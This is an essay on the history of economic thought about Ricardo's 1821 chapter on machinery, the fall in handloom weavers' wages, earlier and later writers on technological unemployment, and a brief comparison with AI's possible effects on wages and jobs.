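Ricardo seems to have noticed the problem with his earlier view of machinery while reading. In Online Library of Liberty's *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, Piero Sraffa, the editor of Ricardo's collected works, finds that Ricardo had apparently not yet changed his view on 29 November 1820, and that Malthus knew of the change by 12 March 1821. Ricardo had spent most of the second half of 1820 at Gatcomb, his country house, revising his book and writing notes on Malthus's new *Principles of Political Economy*. Malthus had quoted Barton's claim that the demand for labour grows only with circulating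 capital, and denied that the distinction between circulating and fixed capital mattered for a whole nation. Ricardo commented that the distinction might not matter to a capitalist but was of the greatest importance to people who live by wages. Another of his notes already contained the case of horses replacing men.

Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, review explanations for Ricardo's change of mind about machinery. Hollander thinks that reading Malthus may have planted the idea, "consciously or not". John Henderson and John Davis, in a 1997 biography of Ricardo, credit Barton, but suggest that the weavers' protests and the repressive laws that followed may have sent Ricardo back to Barton's arguments. These explanations overlap more than they conflict, since Ricardo met Barton's argument again when he read Malthus.

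J. L. Mallet, who dined at Ricardo's house in 1820, wrote in his diary three years later that he had objected over dinner to the usual praise of machinery. According to Mallet, Ricardo disagreed at the time but later told him that the objection had led him to reconsider and write the chapter. Mallet may have exaggerated his own part, but he too credited an argument, rather than a scene of distress, with changing Ricardo's mind.

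When McCulloch attacked the chapter in June 1821, he warned that if Ricardo was right, the laws against the Luddites were a disgrace. This gave Ricardo an obvious opportunity to mention the weavers, but he instead replied that his conclusions were "as demonstrable as any of the truths of geometry" and that he was astonished only "that I should so long have failed to see them".

An argument therefore seems a more likely immediate cause than events, though events may have made Ricardo readier to listen. He made a point of saying in the chapter that workers' opinion of machines was not mere prejudice, and he is unlikely to have done so if workers had been quiet. Henderson and Davis's version, in which the protests sent him back to a theory he already knew, fits the dates and letters best. Acemoglu and Johnson's "likely" seems a little too strong for their version.

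Later accounts have dropped the word. In *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a May 2026 brief on the article, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative wrote that Ricardo changed his mind "after witnessing firsthand the collapse of weavers' wages". Knowable Magazine told much the same story in 2025 in *What happens to the weavers?*. Acemoglu and Johnson encouraged this by using "first-hand" themselves, but they describe a seat on a committee in Westminster.

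### What happened to the weavers

The fall in weavers' pay is well documented, whether or not Ricardo saw it. Acemoglu and Johnson take most of their figures from a series that the statistician George Henry Wood published in 1910. There were 240 old pence (written "d") in a pound.

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly pay, handloom weavers | 240d | 99d |
| Weekly pay, cotton factory workers | 121d | 124d |
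| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Number of factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| All cotton workers | 274,000 | 366,000 |

Acemoglu and Johnson give the 1820 total as 336,000 in their text, which looks like a slip. The two groups in their table add up to 366,000, and only that total gives their average wage of 108d. They also write that weavers in 1820 earned over 25 per cent less than factory workers, but the figures give 20 per cent less. Neither slip affects their argument.

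Weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. In 1835 a parliamentary committee worked out how much food a weaver's weekly pay could buy, averaging the weights of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The average fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820. This measure is crude because potatoes dominate the average, and the weavers who gave evidence had reason to exaggerate because they wanted help. But witnesses with no sympathy for them reported the same decline. Weavers were also paid by the piece and worked longer as rates fell, so their hourly pay probably fell faster than the weekly figures show.

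Some weavers stayed at home because they hated the discipline of the mills, but most had little choice. Cotton factories added only 36,000 workers in those fourteen years, too few to absorb the trade's 184,000 people even if every new job had gone to a weaver.

Other workers did not gain enough to offset this. A Northumberland miner earned about the same a day in 1822 as in 1800. In the series that Acemoglu and Johnson prefer, economy-wide real wages were roughly flat into the 1820s. Gregory Clark instead estimates that real wages rose 40 per cent between 1770 and 1833, but even his figures show little improvement until well into the 1810s.

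### How much of it was the power loom?

Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. In the first decade of the century a power loom worked hardly faster than a handloom. Suppose, generously, that each one in 1813 did the work of two hand weavers. Together they replaced about 4,800 people in a trade of 212,000, or 2 per cent. By 1820 the machines were better. If each then did the work of four weavers, they matched nearly a quarter of the trade. (The multiples of two and four are guesses. By the mid-1820s the real figure was as high as seven and a half.)

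The power loom could have done real damage by 1820, but it can't explain a fall in weavers' pay that started much earlier. The rate for weaving a piece of muslin at Bolton was already dropping after 1800, when almost nobody wove cotton on power looms.

Acemoglu and Johnson also give evidence for another explanation, though they emphasize it less, which is that new weavers entering the trade drove down pay. Weaving was easy to learn, needed little money to start and could be done at home. High pay attracted people, and the number of weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806 and 240,000 in 1820. Some of the new weavers were former spinners, so machines may also have contributed to the early fall in pay, through the spinning mill rather than the power loom.

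The end of the war with France may also have lowered weavers' earnings. A weaving family of six near Colne in Lancashire could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 34 in 1815, 27 in 1816 and 23 by 1820. Most of the drop came in the first two years, around the time the war ended. Power looms were spreading too, but factories employed only about 7,000 more weavers in 1817 than in 1813. Ricardo blamed low wages after 1815 partly on discharged soldiers looking for work, and weaving was an obvious trade for them to try. Figures from one district can't show how much each cause contributed, but they make it hard to argue that the power loom was the main cause before 1820.

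The power loom's worst effects came after Ricardo's warning. Acemoglu and Johnson cite the historian E. H. Hunt for their account, yet Hunt wrote that mechanisation forced wages down most decisively "after 1820". Britain had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833, when the Colne family's earnings were down to 12 shillings. The number of hand weavers held up until 1831, then fell to 53,000 in 1847 and 3,000 in 1862. It is doubtful that Ricardo had already witnessed this harm when he warned that machines could hurt workers, but it did follow his warning. Cloth output rose throughout, however, and the harm did not come about in the way he had described.

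### Jobs or wages

In this article, Acemoglu and Johnson disagree surprisingly little with Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth's account of the Industrial Revolution. They write that there was "no mass unemployment" and that employment grew in many industries. They also quote Mokyr and colleagues' concession that wages lagged for longer than a working lifetime, and they thank Mokyr for comments on their draft.

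The two groups differ over what to measure and over what period. Between 1806 and 1820, employment in cotton rose by a third, while the average cotton worker's real wage fell by about half. Anyone who asks whether machines abolished work will therefore conclude that the fear was mistaken, and anyone who asks about pay will conclude that it was justified. If the period is extended to 1900, the first conclusion looks stronger, and the second becomes that workers waited a long time for higher wages. Küsters and Schneider read 153 economics articles that mention technological unemployment and found that few define it carefully. They point out that the same data can confirm or refute it, depending on how many people must lose work and for how long.

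Ricardo had warned of both lost jobs and lower living standards. In cotton, up to 1820, only living standards had fallen. Calling him "terribly wrong" because of the job figures, or vindicated because of the wage figures, therefore ignores half of his warning.

### The application to AI

Acemoglu and Johnson think AI could repeat the weavers' experience if firms use it mainly to replace people and monitor those who remain, but could raise wages if firms use it to give people new tasks. Knowable Magazine reports the economist David Autor's example of the second use, an AI tool that has helped clinicians with no experience of lung ultrasound take good scans. There is still little evidence on which use prevails. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative supports its 2026 warning with the fall in real wages that earlier automation has caused since 1980, and gives no figures for AI's effect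 on jobs. Jed Kolko observes that AI has had little visible effect on the labour market so far. That is some reassurance, but wages can fall before jobs disappear. Handloom weavers were at their most numerous in 1820, when their pay had already fallen by more than half.

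## Whether Ricardo was the first, and how other surveys place him

Ricardo was neither the first person nor the first economist to worry that machines would take away workers' livelihoods. Mokyr and colleagues themselves quote Thomas Mortimer, who objected to saw mills half a century before "On Machinery". The fear is also older than economics. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, repeat a story that when William Lee applied for a patent on his stocking frame of 1589, Elizabeth I told him it would make beggars of her subjects.

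### Writers before Ricardo

Küsters and Schneider start their history with Aristotle, who remarked in the *Politics* that if a shuttle could weave by itself, masters would not need slaves. They think the remark could be hopeful, since it imagines less forced labour, or ominous, since the ancient household depended on slavery. Ricardo's chapter is about how wage earners would support themselves once nobody needed to hire them, a question Aristotle did not ask.

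English writers came to that question through foreign trade. Küsters and Schneider list John Cary's 1699 discourse on the East India trade among the early works on the subject, and Henry Martyn's *Considerations on the East-India Trade* (1701) set out the argument at length. English clothworkers were complaining that Indian cloth had taken their work, and Martyn stated their case as forcefully as he could before answering it. He reckoned that perhaps £4 of the price of a £6 piece of Indian muslin went to customs duties and dealers' gains, which left at most £2 for labour, while almost the whole price of a £6 piece of English cloth paid for labour. Importing was therefore a way of getting cloth with less work. On this view, Norwich and Canterbury, which made similar cloth, were already close to beggary, and workers who moved to other trades would pull down everyone's wages.

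Martyn replied that lower prices would enlarge the old trades and create new ones, without any fall in wages. He thought that "arts, and mills, and engines" saved labour just as the India trade did, and he expected the trade to encourage people to invent more of them. Cafe Hayek (2009), in *economizing on resource use*, picks out as a favourite Martyn's harsher claim that if one worker now does what three did before, and the other two have to sit still, the kingdom "loses nothing by their sitting still". The kingdom's output may not fall, but the two idle workers lose their wages. Ricardo made a similar choice in his 1817 letter to Barton, when he measured the country's gain and left out what the workers consumed.

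Steuart, a Scottish economist, devoted a chapter of his 1767 treatise to whether machines harm the state or its population. He was mostly in favour of them. In passages that *The Creation of Capitalism* (2025) quotes, he called labour-saving methods "absolutely indispensable" and praised machines for lowering the price of manufactures. He conceded that a machine introduced all at once throws many people out of work, which he compared to the dust raised by sweeping a room. In 1748, Montesquieu had doubted whether water mills were as useful as people said, because they had put so many people out of work.

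Jean-Baptiste Say, a French economist with experience of the cotton industry, set out most of the arguments of the later debate in his *Treatise on Political Economy* of 1803. Küsters and Schneider report that he admitted the distress of displaced workers but called it a "transient evil". He argued that machines spread slowly, which gives the government time to employ people on canals, roads or churches. He added that people are needed to build and maintain the machines, and that cheaper goods benefit workers along with everyone else. Say thought it useless for a country to ban machines, since producers elsewhere would adopt them and take its customers. Ricardo's warning that capital would go abroad is similar.

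The Swiss economist Sismondi was much more worried. In 1819 he attacked economists' confidence in machinery, and Say replied in a later edition that such critics exaggerated the temporary harm and underrated the permanent benefit. Vivarelli (2007), in *Innovation and Employment*, names Sismondi among the economists who noticed that dismissed workers stop buying things. Demand for goods therefore falls before lower prices can raise it.

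John Barton, whose pamphlet Ricardo read in 1817, came closest to anticipating "On Machinery". *Technology and Unemployment*, an article in a Portuguese government journal, quotes his claim that "a given increase of wealth does not always create an equal demand for labour". Barton reasoned that manufacturers and farmers can put their savings into machinery or into hiring, and that which they prefer depends on wages relative to the value of output.

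Ricardo was not the first to worry about this, and Barton had already supplied part of the reasoning. But defenders of machinery could ignore Barton because he was a minor figure, and they expected Sismondi to disagree because he already opposed Ricardo's school. Ricardo was the leading theorist on the defenders' side, and he conceded the workers' case in his own main book. McCulloch was so upset because the concession came from his own side. Ricardo supported it with yearly accounts that a reader could check line by line. Unlike Mortimer's complaint about saw mills, these accounts also show why the owner has no reason to avoid the harm.

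### Where other surveys start

In a 1942 *American Economic Review* article, quoted at length by the blog EconoSpeak, Hans Neisser credits Ricardo with provoking the debate among the later classical economists. *Technology and Unemployment* instead starts with Barton, claiming that he ended economists' indifference to the effects of mechanisation on jobs and wages. The argument is better dated from Barton, and its influence from Ricardo. "Indifference" is too strong in either case, because Steuart and Say had already written on the subject.

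The two accounts also differ on Ricardo's part in compensation theory, the claim that new machines set off market forces that re-employ the workers the machines displace. According to *Technology and Unemployment*, the theory began with McCulloch's 1821 article and became the majority view despite Ricardo's change of mind. Neisser writes that later economists worked it out by "following Ricardo's lead".

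Classical economists held two different theories about whether displaced workers find new work. McCulloch held that labour, like goods and for the same reason, can never be in general oversupply. According to Neisser, the other classical economists rejected this because they believed employers hire out of circulating capital. John Stuart Mill put the point as "Demand for commodities is not demand for labour". They concluded that displaced workers would normally find work again, but that exceptions were possible, though unlikely. Ricardo's chapter could lead to this second theory, though he thought the exceptions much more likely than his successors did. Neisser saw little merit in either theory.

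### What compensation theory takes from Ricardo

Vivarelli's survey separates six ways in which new jobs might make up for the lost ones.

| Source of new work | Whom Vivarelli credits | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Building the machines | Say | A machine pays only if building it takes less labour than it replaces |
| Lower prices, which raise sales | Steuart, then Say | Dismissed workers buy less, and firms with few competitors may not cut prices |
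| Investment of the innovator's extra profits | Ricardo | Owners may delay, or may invest in more labour-saving machines |
| Lower wages, which encourage hiring | Wicksell | Lower wages also reduce spending |
| Higher wages, where unions win a share of the gains | Economists in Keynes's tradition | This depended on the wage bargains of the 1950s and 1960s |
| New products | Say | New products may only replace old ones |

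Ricardo's earlier stocking example shows how the price mechanism can fall short, because sales only double when they would have to quadruple to save every job. The displaced workers then depend on one of the other mechanisms.

The mechanism Vivarelli takes from Ricardo differs slightly from the one in the chapter. On Vivarelli's account, an innovator's costs fall before prices do, and the extra profit made in the meantime goes into new investment. Ricardo described this temporary profit, but as part of the opinion he was giving up. The savings he relied on in 1821 come only after prices have fallen. Vivarelli's version therefore starts creating jobs almost at once, while Ricardo's workers have to wait for owners to save out of their ordinary income.

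Ricardo also has a claim to the wage mechanism, because of his 1820 letter to McCulloch.

Vivarelli contrasts "working class opinion", a phrase he attributes to Ricardo, with economists' confidence that the market would compensate the workers. But on the page he cites, Ricardo agreed with the workers. Corrocher, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Innovation and the Labor Market*, cite the whole of "On Machinery" as a source of compensation theory and name Karl Marx as the notable exception to classical economists' belief in it. They have grounds for including Ricardo, since he did expect compensation in the end, but their survey does not indicate that the chapter is famous for conceding the opposite case.

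Corrocher and colleagues also find the old theory in a recent model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In that model, automation displaces workers, and then lower prices, new investment and new tasks raise the demand for labour again. They match these forces to the classical mechanisms and complain that the model leaves out the objections of Marx and Keynes. Acemoglu therefore appears on both sides of Ricardo's argument, which is reasonable because Ricardo took both sides himself.

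The evidence on compensation depends heavily on whether economists look at individual firms or whole industries. Vivarelli reports a study of French manufacturing between 1986 and 1990 in which firms that introduced new products or new methods gained jobs. Across whole industries, new products added jobs, but new methods reduced employment because the innovating firms took business from their rivals. Vivarelli concludes that compensation is always at work but that nobody can assume in advance that it will be complete, a view Ricardo could have accepted.

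### How economists use the term

Ricardo never used the phrase "technological unemployment". Küsters and Schneider trace it to the American economist Sumner Slichter in 1928. They searched the full text of twelve leading journals, starting with the first issues, and found 153 articles. They removed 20 that were not really research or had the phrase only in a reference, and read the other 133.

| Question | What the 133 articles contain |
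|---|---|
| Is it possible? | 97 state or imply that it is, 4 that it is not, 32 give no view |
| Has it happened? | 36 state or imply that it has, and 26 of these give examples |
| Do they define it? | 85 do not, 48 do, mostly in a few words |
| How long does it last? | 30 treat it only as temporary, 3 only as permanent, 5 as either, 95 give no duration |

The phrase is a passing mention in 76 of the articles and a main topic in only 24. The most common example is the United States in the 1920s and 1930s, ahead of the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Küsters and Schneider were surprised that so few economists call technological unemployment impossible, because they expected sceptics to discuss it as often as believers. That expectation may be wrong, since an economist who thinks the idea is empty has little reason to write about it. Küsters and Schneider concede that the apparent agreement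 may rest on a misunderstanding, because different economists may be agreeing that different things are possible.

They also counted references to seven thinkers, from Aristotle to Joseph Schumpeter, and to ideas associated with them. The median article has one such reference, while one article has 137. Mentions of Ricardo jump in the 1980s because of two articles about his chapter, one of them by Samuelson. References to the seven as a group have declined since 2000. Most economists who use the phrase therefore do not discuss Ricardo at any length.

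Küsters and Schneider found that some articles misread the classic texts, but they did not count errors about Ricardo. Their example is Keynes, whose remarks on the unemployment of 1930 some writers take for a prediction. Küsters and Schneider's own summary table lists "permanent unemployment" among Ricardo's key concepts, although they explain elsewhere that employment in his account may return to its earlier level. They also call his argument a "wage-fund" theory in the table, citing Mokyr and colleagues for the label. A reader who relies on surveys could easily think Ricardo's argument gloomier and simpler than it is.

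### One history, several verdicts

Küsters and Schneider propose defining technological unemployment as losing work because of new technology or methods and not finding new work immediately. Writers would then specify whether it affects the whole economy, one occupation or particular people, and whether it is permanent. Küsters and Schneider point out that Mokyr and colleagues first connect the term with the "widespread" replacement of labour by machines but later seem to apply it to people who are only temporarily out of work.

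Hillary Vipond's research on Victorian bootmaking, which Schneider and Vipond summarise, shows that whether the fear of machines proved true can depend on how technological unemployment is defined. As the British industry mechanised, about 150,000 jobs disappeared and about 142,000 new ones appeared. The net loss of about 8,000 would hardly show in a national unemployment rate, so an economist who counts technological unemployment only when that rate rises would say the fear had proved false. But the existing bootmakers did not move into the new jobs. If they spent time out of work, they were technologically unemployed both as an occupation and as individuals, and by either of those definitions the fear was justified.

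Ricardo's example needs both labels, since the damage is widespread but not permanent. Evidence that jobs eventually returned can't refute it. The proposed definitions are less useful for the handloom weavers, because those still weaving in 1820, for less than half their former pay, do not count as unemployed. The definitions would clarify the argument about jobs but leave out the loss that Acemoglu and Johnson care about most.

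A further problem, Neisser argued in 1942, is that unemployment figures alone can't confirm or refute a theory about machines, because other forces create and destroy jobs while machines are spreading. He compared using them that way to rejecting the law of gravity because few people are falling at any given moment. Still, his preliminary research had convinced him that popular opinion vastly exaggerated how much unemployment was technological.

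### The histories that Schneider and Vipond want

Schneider and Vipond complain that debates about the future of work rely on "simplistic histories" of the British Industrial Revolution. Popular books often have a short historical chapter in which inventions make goods cheaper, some people lose their jobs, new jobs appear and most people are better off by the middle of the nineteenth century. Policy reports include even less history. The UK Future of Work Commission said in 2017 that the past is almost always the best guide to the future, then covered technological and economic history since the seventeenth century in three short paragraphs. In the May 2023 version of their paper, Schneider and Vipond wrote that such histories give "an overly optimistic view" of earlier upheavals. In the November version, they made the milder charge that these histories narrow and distort what people expect.

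They disagree with Mokyr and colleagues about whether machines caused large and lasting job losses. They argue that economists came to believe this had not happened partly because nobody had good figures. Their most important example is hand spinning, which employed up to 10 per cent of the British population in 1770. Schneider found that machines eliminated the occupation, that few replacement jobs appeared and that the loss lasted at least into the 1830s. Most of these spinners were women, so historians who measured unemployment mainly among men could easily miss them.

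Schneider's findings suggest that a great many hand spinners did not take up weaving, though some certainly did. This also complicates Acemoglu and Johnson's account, in which many of them did. Acemoglu and Johnson's employment figures for cotton begin in 1806 and cover weavers and factory workers, so they do not show what had happened to hand spinners. Hand spinning seems a better case than the power loom for judging whether Ricardo was right to fear for jobs as well as wages, but it does not show that total output fell, as it does in his main example.

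Schneider and Vipond want historians to follow displaced workers and their children over decades, and to find out why some places never recovered. They also want comparisons between countries and closer study of how resistance changed the machines that employers adopted and what the new jobs were like. Digitised census records now make some of this possible. One study they cite found that when American telephone companies automated their switchboards in the early twentieth century, the existing operators moved into worse-paid jobs or stopped working.

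Their own treatment of the early economists is less careful. They list Ricardo with Aristotle, Say, Marx and Keynes as writers who worried about *permanent* technological unemployment, but Say, Keynes and Ricardo all expected the harm to pass.
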